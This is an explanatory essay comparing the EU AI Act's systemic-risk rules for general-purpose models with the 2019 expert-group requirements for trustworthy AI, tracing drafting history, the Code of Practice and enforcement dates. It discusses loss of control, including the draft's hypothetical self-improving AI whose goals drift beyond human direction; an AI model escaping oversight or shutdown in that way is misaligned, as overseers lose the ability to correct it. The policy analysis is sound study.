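# Systemic risk in the EU's general-purpose AI rules and the 2019 requirements for trustworthy AI

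## The seven requirements, the systemic-risk rules and the question between them

"Systemic risk" is a legal category in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act). It covers dangers that can reach a large part of society at once and that come with the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents. Companies that offer such models in Europe must look for these dangers and reduce them. One of the dangers is that people could lose control of a model.

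In 2019, five years before the Act, a group of advisers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, listed seven requirements they thought a trustworthy AI system should meet. The list has headings for human oversight, safety and the good of society, but none for systemic risk. Parts of it later became law for certain uses of AI. The rules on systemic risk developed alongside those parts, but they cover a different subject, apply to different parties and follow a different timetable.

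### The list of 2019

The advisers were the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), 52 people whom the Commission appointed in 2018. They released a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the three components of trustworthy AI in the guidelines. Trustworthy AI is lawful, respecting applicable laws and regulations; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and with regard to the social surroundings in which people use it.

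The seven requirements turn these components into properties that an AI system should have:

- *Human agency and oversight.* A system should help people to make informed decisions and should support their fundamental rights. People must also be able to supervise it, by intervening in single decisions (human-in-the-loop), by monitoring it as it runs (human-on-the-loop) or by deciding whether and how to use it at all (human-in-command).
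- *Technical robustness and safety.* A system should withstand attacks, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fallback plan for the case that something goes wrong. The aim is to prevent unintentional harm or keep it small.
- *Privacy and data governance.* Whoever runs a system should protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of the data, and control who has access to them.
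- *Transparency.* It should be possible to trace how a system reached a result and to explain the result in terms that suit the listener. People should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.
- *Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.* A system should be free of unfair bias and open to everyone, whatever their disabilities, and its makers should involve the people it affects.
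- *Societal and environmental well-being.* AI systems should benefit all human beings, future generations included. Their makers should consider the environment, other living beings and the effects on society.
- *Accountability.* Someone must answer for a system and its outcomes. Auditors should be able to examine its algorithms, data and design, and people whom it harms should have a way to obtain redress.

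The guidelines came with a checklist, which organisations tested between 26 June and 1 December 2019. In July 2020 the HLEG released a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which developers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their own work) can use to assess themselves. It was voluntary, and no authority reviewed the answers.

### Systems and models

All seven are requirements for AI systems. The systemic-risk rules concern general-purpose AI models, and a good deal turns on the difference.

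A model consists of numerical parameters learned from data and the architecture that arranges them. A system consists of a model and the other components that make it usable, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed this distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a system built on the model GPT-3.5. Another company could build a tutoring app or a tool for sorting job applications on the same model, and each would be a separate system.

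The same example shows why this distinction matters to lawyers. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the authority had restricted the service, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model, where the restrictions could not affect them. They also describe a case in which the problem lay outside the model. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene output because it found that the components they had put around the model had elicited it.

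Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". They attribute the gap to AI governance writers' long-standing focus on systems. The HLEG's list also focuses on systems.

The AI Act has rules for both AI systems and AI models. The strictest rules for systems depend mostly on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends it for. A system is "high-risk" if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if it serves certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, access to schools or border control. The rules for models depend on generality. A general-purpose AI model performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different systems. A provider that integrates its own general-purpose model into a high-risk system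 has to comply with both sets of duties, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide to the legislation by the law firm DLA Piper.

### From general-purpose models to systemic risk

Only some general-purpose models fall under the systemic-risk rules. The Act picks them out by means of two definitions, both of which accompany the text of Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*, part of an online edition of the Act by a non-profit organisation. *High-impact capabilities*, in Article 3(64), are capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Systemic risk*, in Article 3(65), is a risk that meets several conditions together:

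- It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the reach of the models, or from negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable, on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the maker of the model through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products.

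Under the first definition, the bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, so a model that was once at the frontier can fall below that bar without having become any safer. People disagree about how to read the definition of systemic risk, especially the word "specific". In practice, much depends on the Act's presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model individually.

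The duties come in two layers. The first, Article 53, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*, this documentation must cover the training and testing process and the evaluation results. Providers must also tell the firms that build on their model what it can do and what its limits are, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Arab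 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

These are duties to inform, so a provider could fulfil all of them with a dangerous model as long as it documented the model properly.

Article 55 adds obligations that apply only to models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or help them do harm. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level. It must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that the provider must notify the Commission that it has such a model.

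The duty to assess and mitigate covers systemic risks that may come from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use, according to RGPD's *Article 55*, another online copy of the law. The duty therefore includes risks that arise while a model has no users outside the company training it, whereas the HLEG's requirements concern a system that somebody builds for users and puts to work.

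### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves open which risks a company should look for and how thoroughly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other specialists. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool with three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control, meaning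 that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the Safety and Security chapter on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement at the head of Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Their examples in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems". Its signatories accept, however, that an assessment should cover the system's architecture and the other software into which a model may be integrated, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, because these change what the model does. The duty therefore falls on model providers, but they have to assess more than the model itself.

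About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet's (2025) Euronews report on the launch. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias and Black Forest Labs. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. It declined to sign at the outset, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The number of signatures is a poor measure of the Safety and Security chapter's reach, because a firm without a systemic-risk model can sign it and have nothing to do under it for now.

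Signing the Code has practical benefits for a company but does not settle whether it obeys the law. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate means of showing compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi wrote that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But the Act gives its strongest protection, a formal presumption of conformity, only to companies that follow a European harmonised standard, and only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. *Article 55* gives no such presumption to a company that follows a code. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a temporary measure until the standards exist. A signatory can therefore follow the Code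 and still breach the Act, while a company that does not sign can comply by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission must then assess. Meta refused to sign the Code, but Articles 53 and 55 still apply to it as they do to other companies.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. A second law, the Digital Omnibus for AI, amended the Act to simplify it and moved some of those dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The timetable below combines information from DLA Piper and Arab 48.

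| Rules | Who must follow them | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's powers to enforce these two articles, with fines | (the Commission acts against providers) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | Providers and deployers of certain systems | 2 August 2026 |
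| New ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Providers and deployers of these systems | 2 December 2027 (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers of these systems | 2 August 2028 (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2027) |

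DLA Piper gives an even later date, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so a provider's current duties depend partly on when it released its model.

The Commission began to use its new powers within a month. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which companies must answer accurately or risk a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. One, about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, went to companies that the Commission has not named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48, writing in October, gave the figure of more than 30 for the replies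 about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more specific, and if it is right, the number of companies answering for their safety measures is not public. A request does not mean that a company has broken any rule. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

Nothing comparable has happened with the rules derived from the seven requirements, because most of those rules do not apply yet. The link is clear in the Act's articles on high-risk systems. Article 10 covers data governance and includes a duty to examine data for bias, Article 13 covers transparency towards deployers, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accountability has become requirements for documentation, logging and quality management. Only societal and environmental well-being has no article of its own in this group. Recital 27 repeats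 all seven as principles, but recitals only guide how a law is interpreted and are not binding.

The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first of these articles would have begun to apply to sensitive uses. As a result, in December 2026 the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants has no duty under the Act to design it so that a person can oversee and stop it, though data protection and equality law still apply. The systemic-risk rules have become enforceable first, even though they rest on a newer idea than the seven requirements. The developer of a frontier model has had to assess and mitigate systemic risks since August 2025 and can now be fined for failing to do so.

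This order is weak evidence of which idea is better. The legislators chose to postpone the high-risk articles, and they could as easily have kept the original dates or applied the older list first.

### The question and four tests

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the Union has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, as Arab 48 reported in October 2026. Her claim leaves open which tools would deal with them. Did society-wide risks and the risk of losing control of a model need their own legal category, or could the seven requirements have covered them if they had been taken seriously and given legal force?

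The list arguably covers more than the gap in its headings suggests, because its language is broad. A system that nobody can shut down plainly fails the requirement of human oversight, and one that helps an attacker disable a power grid is hard to reconcile with the well-being of society. The requirements were written for systems, but a legislature can apply them to models as well. Article 53 comes close to doing this by making model providers document their work and disclose limits. On this view, the systemic-risk rules apply the old requirements of safety, oversight and accountability to a new kind of product, under a new name.

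But such broad language may not achieve much. A requirement to consider the effects on society covers nearly everything, so it gives an engineer very little guidance. The list also relies on whoever builds or uses a particular system to carry it out. A firm that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model has neither the access nor the expertise to find out whether that model could help to make a pathogen. The model's developer could find out, but does not have a particular system in mind. If this is right, better enforcement of the list would not have been enough, because its duties would have fallen on the wrong people.

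The dispute is hard to settle in general and easier for one kind of risk at a time. Four tests are useful for each.

1. Do the seven requirements, as written, direct anyone to the risk? It is not enough that a reader who already has the risk in mind can find a heading for it. Somebody who works through the list in good faith, without that prior knowledge, should arrive at the risk.
2. Whom do the requirements address, about what object, and when? A duty can have the right content and still miss, as the Italian order against ChatGPT may have done when it dealt with the service and left the model alone. Timing matters too, since some risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it only internally.
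3. Could a system meet all seven requirements and leave the risk unchanged? If a system can be accurate, fair, private, well documented and under supervision while the danger stays as it was, the gap lies in the content of the list, and legal force would not close it.
4. Do the systemic-risk rules do better? They have limits of their own. They reach only models at the frontier of capability, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that serve research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which sits awkwardly with the duty in Article 55 to assess risks that come from development. A harm that many modest systems cause together may escape them entirely.

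If a risk fails only the test of addressee, object and timing, lawmakers could have kept the list of requirements and applied it to model developers, so a new category was a convenience. If a system could meet all seven requirements and still pose the risk, lawmakers needed something the list did not contain. It would be unfair to fault the HLEG for issuing non-binding guidelines, since the group had no power to make law and the Code of Practice is also voluntary. The fair comparison is between what the guidelines and the Code would achieve if everyone they apply to followed them.

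## What the expert group wrote about long-term and large-scale risks, 2018 to 2019

On 18 December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public comment. The draft mentioned the possibility that people might lose control of an advanced AI system. The group cut most of that passage before it presented the final guidelines less than four months later, but it strengthened the general wording on severe risk in its requirements. Both changes are relevant to whether the seven requirements could have served the purpose that the AI Act later gave to the systemic-risk rules.

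### Longer-term concerns in the draft

The draft's first chapter lists five "critical concerns". Four are about uses of AI that already existed or were in development: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, citizen scoring, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, is headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

In section 5.5, the group wrote that all AI in 2018 worked in particular domains and needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets. It considered longer-term concerns speculative and perhaps very improbable, but wrote that the harm could in some cases be very high. It concluded that it made sense to keep these concerns in view and to invest in reducing the uncertainty about them, including about "black swans", events so rare that people may never have observed one. It added in a footnote that scientists cannot compute the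 probability of such an event. The group asked for research and proposed no particular safeguards, perhaps because it had no estimate of the risk to weigh against their cost.

Section 5.5 gives three examples, each with a footnote:

- *Artificial consciousness* would mean systems that have subjective experiences. The group worried that such systems could suffer, and that people might have to grant them rights.
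- *Artificial moral agents* would reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could conflict with keeping responsibility in human hands.
- *Unsupervised recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI)* would be an AI of general ability that can develop a successor, possibly a more powerful one. It might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had implemented those values carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same through repeated self-improvement.

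The footnote on self-improvement comes closest to what the Code of Practice would call loss of control in 2025, but the Code's definition also covers models that do not improve themselves. The HLEG tied the danger to a hypothetical machine that seemed to belong to "the very distant future", so a reader who did not expect such a machine could dismiss the danger as well. Listing self-improvement with the other two examples probably made it easier to dismiss. One of them was consciousness, which a developer cannot test for without a theory of it, and the group acknowledged that no widely accepted theory existed.

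The draft also covered large-scale dangers outside section 5.5. In the section on autonomous weapons, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of military settings in which people give up almost all control. It supported the European Parliament's September 2018 call for a common, legally binding position on such weapons. In the section on covert AI, it warned that whoever controls AI could manipulate people on an unprecedented scale. These dangers come from how people choose to use AI, while the danger in section 5.5 comes mostly from the system itself.

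In a notice above the draft's list of concerns, the expert group wrote that its members had held "lively discussions" and had not agreed on how far the listed areas raise concerns. In a second notice, in Section 5.5, the group called that section "highly controversial" and asked the public to comment on it in particular.

### What remained in April 2019

The final guidelines cover the longer-term concerns in one paragraph, in a list of examples near the end. The group removed the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its alignment. AGI, artificial consciousness and the other examples are in a footnote, where the group notes that many people consider them unrealistic. The group still asks for regular assessments of these concerns.

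*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, reported that the section had disappeared completely, leaving only a hint in a footnote. This overstates the cut, because the request for regular assessments is in the main text, and it is the only part of the passage that anyone could act on. However, the group did not say who should carry out the assessments or how often.

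### Why the section shrank

The group had little time to settle a dispute. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019, and the final text was due on 20 March, less than seven weeks later. In that time the members also had to work through the public's comments. They met on 14 February to seek consensus in principle on the first two chapters, which included the list of concerns, and on 25 February to do the same for the third. They were to finish the text on 18 and 19 March. This timetable comes from slides by Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the HLEG, for a European Parliament panel on 19 March.

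Industry also had a strong position in the group. According to Metzinger, 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including lobby associations. They reported that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and it does not appear in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC attributed its removal to the head of Digitaleurope, a technology industry lobby association, who declined to comment.

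Klöver and Fanta wrote that two scholars, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the section on long-term risks stayed in the document. The article does not give their reasons or include a reply from either of them, so the account is one-sided. If it is accurate, some of the strongest resistance came from people who worked on AI ethics rather than from industry. Floridi's departure would have been awkward for the group, because it had taken the draft's five ethical principles from AI4People, and he was the first author of that project's published framework.

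Pressure also came from outside the group, though not about this section specifically. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, replied to the consultation that the guidelines should respond to legitimate concerns but not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". It feared that a negative tone would put European students off careers in AI.

Metzinger was disappointed with the result. In his slides, he listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the "unsolved issues" and called the guidelines "short-sighted". In a newspaper commentary the following month, he wrote that they "ignore long-term risks" (extracts are in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*). Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician from outside the group, expressed the same disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). He had worked with Metzinger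 on passages for the guidelines towards the end of the drafting, but none of them reached the final version.

A weakness of these accounts is that they all depend heavily on Metzinger, who had helped to write the lost section. He qualified his criticism, telling Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but should not be ignored, and he considered the guidelines the best document of their kind in the world.

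Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who take long-term risks seriously, argued in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, a paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, that ideas such as AGI and superintelligence receive "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent governance. Their argument suggests a reasonable criticism of the examples chosen in section 5.5, since severe risk can come from a capable model that is neither conscious nor able to redesign itself. The HLEG had described all the AI of its day as domain-specific, so it had no such model to use instead of the hypothetical one.

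### Severe risk in the requirements

The group reorganised the draft's ten requirements into seven for the final text. The new wording covers more of the issues that matter for severe risk.

| Subject | Ten requirements, December 2018 | Seven requirements, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| How much safety work a system needs | More testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy or more impact on people and society | Safety measures in proportion to the magnitude of the risk, which depends on the system's capabilities |
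| When risks arise | Risks "associated with the use" of AI products and services | Also during development: proactive safety work where development itself may be very risky |
| Misuse | Attacks on the system, and abuse of citizens by governments and companies | Attacks on the system, dual use, and abuse by malicious actors |
| Society | No requirement of its own | A requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which includes effects on democracy |

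Most of these changes are in the second requirement, technical robustness and safety. In the draft, safety meant mainly that a system does what it is supposed to do without harming its users, resources or the environment. A system can meet that standard and still be dangerous to people who never use it. For example, a model may answer questions about pathogens accurately, as it is supposed to, without harming the person who asks. The group brought such cases under the requirement by adding dual use, which means that the same ability can serve harmless and harmful ends.

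The link to capabilities is also close to the idea behind the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. The HLEG's version is broader in one respect, because the Act's threshold rises as the most capable models improve, while the HLEG's second requirement depends on what the system itself can do and so still covers a dangerous system after others overtake it. But the group gave no method for measuring capabilities and set no level at which extra duties begin. It left the judgement to whoever was building or using the system.

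Someone who worked through this requirement in good faith would mostly arrive at the misuse risks that the Code later specified. A developer who asks how malicious actors could abuse a powerful model should soon think of cyber-attacks and, with expert advice, of biological or chemical weapons.

For loss of control the answer is less clear. The requirement calls for proactive safety work where the risk may be very high, but a developer who has never considered that a system's goals might drift from those its designers gave it has no reason to start that work. The footnote in section 5.5 would have alerted developers to this possibility. In December the group had described the danger but gave developers little to do about it. By April it had written a suitable duty but removed the description that would have shown developers when the duty applied.

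The sixth requirement is that developers and users should consider a system's effects on society and democracy as well as on individuals. This clearly covers the manipulation of voters. It is less useful for loss of control, because a developer considering a system's social effects will normally assume that someone remains in control of it.

### Whether the list could have held these risks

A list of requirements may be the wrong form for such risks, which would explain the result. The requirements describe how a good system behaves, while section 5.5 is about machines that did not exist. Even in the draft, which discussed AGI, the group did not make that concern one of the ten requirements. The footnote on self-improvement gives this explanation some support. If a system can lose its values even though its designers did everything properly, it could meet every requirement at release and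 become dangerous later.

In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI called for testing throughout a system's life cycle, "especially after deployment", and described trustworthy AI as a continuous process. It also wanted systems to have a mechanism for fail-safe shutdown. Under that approach, a system that changed itself would need a new assessment. This would work only if the assessors could keep up with the changes and someone could still stop the system, and both are in doubt when people are losing control of it.

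The list also covers more than the properties of systems. In the introduction to the final guidelines, the group called for a "holistic and systemic approach" that goes beyond the technology itself. Accountability is more a duty of organisations than a feature of software. The draft's recommended methods for meeting the requirements include ethics boards, training, codes of conduct, standards and regulation. In a footnote on the most autonomous systems, which would have to understand rules and conventions, the group concluded that some form of legal framework and international conventions seem necessary. The group also called its list non-exhaustive, so an eighth requirement on severe or society-wide risk would have been consistent with the document.

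Metzinger raised a more basic objection to this approach in his commentary. He argued that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. This is a strong objection to requirements such as accuracy and resilience, which make a system more useful to anyone who controls it. It has less force against accountability or the duty to prevent abuse, but the guidelines rely on organisations to assess themselves, and an organisation that intends to do harm will not report itself. An open-ended list does not help much, because it allows people to add risks without requiring anyone to look for them.

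The evidence better supports the other explanation, that the group could have included these risks but did not agree to do so. The draft plainly records the disagreement. The second requirement in the final text shows that the members could write a general duty tied to capabilities, and extend it to development, when they did not have to endorse a particular scenario. If they had agreed, the form of the list would not have stopped them from adding a sentence there about systems that escape human direction.

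Keeping section 5.5 in full would have achieved much less. It called for investment in understanding long-term risks, which is not a task for a team preparing one product. The draft's assessment list was mainly for teams responsible for systems that interact with people directly or indirectly. Judging how close the whole field is to self-improving AI requires access to the work of many developers, including unreleased work. The HLEG could recommend regular assessments, but as a temporary advisory group, it had no power to demand that kind of information.

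The self-assessment list of July 2020 (ALTAI) did not fill this gap. According to the European Commission, the list follows the seven requirements. The paragraph on longer-term concerns belonged to none of them, so the list had no heading for it. A company could still raise a large-scale danger under safety or societal well-being, but only for its own system, and separate self-assessments do not amount to a regular review of the field.

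By 2020 the Commission was turning from guidelines to law. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, responded to its White Paper that year in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They welcomed the proposal to check AI before it goes on sale, but warned that simply dividing sectors into high-risk and low-risk would let through systems whose harm appears in unexpected uses or only in the medium term.

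## From trustworthiness to risk classes, 2019 to 2021

The Commission had only outlined a simple division into high-risk and low-risk sectors when Metzinger and Coeckelbergh objected to it. In April 2021, fourteen months after the White Paper, the Commission proposed a law that would make parts of the seven requirements compulsory, but only for certain uses of AI. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission followed the expert group's recommendation in sorting AI by risk.

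### The group's advice on regulation

The AI HLEG wrote in its draft guidelines of December 2018 that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation, which it would cover in a second document. That document, released in June 2019, contains 33 recommendations, according to the European Commission's official notice, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Many of them concern funding, skills and small firms' use of AI.

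The group recommended a risk-based approach to regulation in general and a precautionary one for AI that poses particular risks, according to ALLAI's summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. ALLAI's founders contributed to the group's document. A risk-based approach makes rules stricter as the danger grows, while a precautionary approach lets authorities act against a severe danger before the evidence is complete. The group also returned to the "red lines" that had disappeared from its guidelines. It asked policymakers to define them with stakeholders and to ban the mass scoring of individuals.

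Ní Cheallacháin (2019) reported in *An EU Approach to AI* that the group suggested "risk classes" to keep the response proportionate, and warned that "prescriptive regulation" could hold back innovation. She linked the suggestion to uses of AI that harm society as a whole, such as autonomous weapons and tools for cyber-attacks, so large-scale harm was part of the case for risk classes in 2019. The Commission's later proposal excluded systems made only for military purposes.

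The EU's high-level group on AI recommended that policymakers consider a compulsory trustworthiness assessment for systems that could significantly affect human lives, according to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019). The group's assessment list had questions under all seven requirements, so a compulsory assessment would presumably have kept them together, including societal well-being. The duty would have depended on a system's potential impact, regardless of the purpose its maker stated. But a duty to assess is weaker than a duty to meet a standard, since a company could find a problem and sell the system anyway.

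Critics wanted firmer rules. Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now, quoted in its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, said that Europe needed clear safeguards, red lines and enforcement more than wider use of AI. Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief from the German think tank cep, found the guidelines too vague for companies to apply directly. They agreed that a nuclear reactor needs stricter safety standards than a music recommender. But because the HLEG had set no standard for either, they thought companies would play down their risks to meet minimum standards of their own.

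### A risky sector and a risky use

In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission reported that more than 350 organisations had tested the HLEG's assessment list. They said that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission was looking for gaps in the law, which may not be where the dangers are greatest. It also wanted to limit changes to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". The HLEG had proposed no particular safeguards for its longer-term concerns, so they could hardly have met that condition.

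The Commission planned to treat an application as high-risk if it met two criteria together:

- The application is used in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
- The particular use is also likely to create significant risks, for example of injury, death or serious effects on someone's legal rights.

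The second criterion was meant to exempt harmless software in risky sectors. The Commission's example was a hospital's appointment system, where a flaw would normally not be serious enough to justify new legislation. But the two criteria would also have missed dangerous uses in unlisted sectors, so the Commission made exceptions. AI for recruitment, AI that affects workers' rights, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) would be high-risk in every sector.

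High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with extra rules for biometric identification. The Commission wrote that it had taken the HLEG's guidelines into account, but this list is already narrower than theirs. It covers non-discrimination mainly under training data and omits societal and environmental well-being.

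In the White Paper, the Commission also wrote that developers largely define and constrain how an AI product behaves, and that humans determine the goals it pursues. This assumption matters for loss of control. In section 5.5 of its draft, the HLEG had described a system whose goals might change despite careful design. The Commission recognised that products can change after sale, through software updates or further learning, and suggested assessing them repeatedly, but it treated this mainly as a product safety problem.

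Some responses to the White Paper criticised both the criteria and the harms they covered. The think tank cep, in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, supported limiting the duties to high-risk uses but argued that the definition was too imprecise because nobody could tell when a risk was "significant". In *Additional Comments on European Commision White Paper on AI* (2020), the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked for more than two levels of risk, monitoring of systems that keep learning, and the inclusion of harms to society in risk assessments. The Commission did adopt more levels, but it gave much less attention to harms to society.

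### Four classes in April 2021

Among the options in its impact assessment, the European Commission considered binding rules for all AI, binding rules for high-risk AI alone, and the latter combined with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems. It chose the combination. The proposal merged the two criteria of the White Paper into a list of uses, and commentators usually describe the result as four classes:

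- *Prohibited practices* (Article 5). The Commission proposed to ban AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits the vulnerabilities of certain groups, where this is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places. The recitals that EU Monitor reproduces distinguish this "real-time" identification from identification after the event, which the ban did not cover.
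- *High-risk systems* (Article 6). As in the final Act, these were AI in certain regulated products and systems for sensitive uses. The proposal listed the uses in an annex with eight areas, among them essential services and law enforcement.
- *Systems with transparency duties* (Article 52). People would have to learn that they were dealing with a chatbot, that a system was reading their emotions, or that an image or video was a deepfake.
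- *Minimal-risk systems.* All other AI, such as spam filters and most video games, would have no new duties.

The bans turned some of the red lines into proposed law. The HLEG had wanted to end mass scoring in general, but the Commission proposed to ban it only for public authorities.

### What became of each requirement

Articles 9 to 15 of the proposal contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and the Commission stated in its explanatory memorandum that they derived from the HLEG's guidelines. The table shows what happened to each of the guidelines' seven requirements in the proposal. "Users" in the proposal are the organisations that the final Act calls "deployers".

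| Requirement of 2019 | Articles 9 to 15 | What the provider would have to do | What these articles leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it | Helping people to make informed decisions of their own |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Manage risks; ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Dual use, except as foreseeable misuse of a system that is already high-risk |
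| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Check the quality and suitability of the data | Most of privacy, which data protection law covers |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13 | Document the system, make it keep logs, and give users instructions | Explanations for the people whom a decision affects |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, and a clause in 15 | Examine data for bias; prevent a system from reinforcing its own biased results | Access for people with disabilities; a say for affected people |
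| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Nothing | The whole requirement |
| Accountability | 11, 12 | Keep records that authorities can inspect | Redress for people whom the system harms |

Other articles filled some of the gaps. Providers would have to report serious incidents and have a quality management system that includes a description of who is responsible for what.

Fairness lost the most among the requirements that did become binding. The HLEG was concerned with unfair results and with who gets to use a system or influence its design, whereas Article 10 is about data. For example, if a company has rarely promoted women, a hiring tool trained on its complete and accurate personnel records may still rate women lower. A careful provider should notice this when it examines the data for bias, as Article 10 requires, but the article does not directly require fair outcomes. The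 Commission did take the duty seriously, since a breach of Article 10 carried the same maximum fine as a prohibited practice, €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

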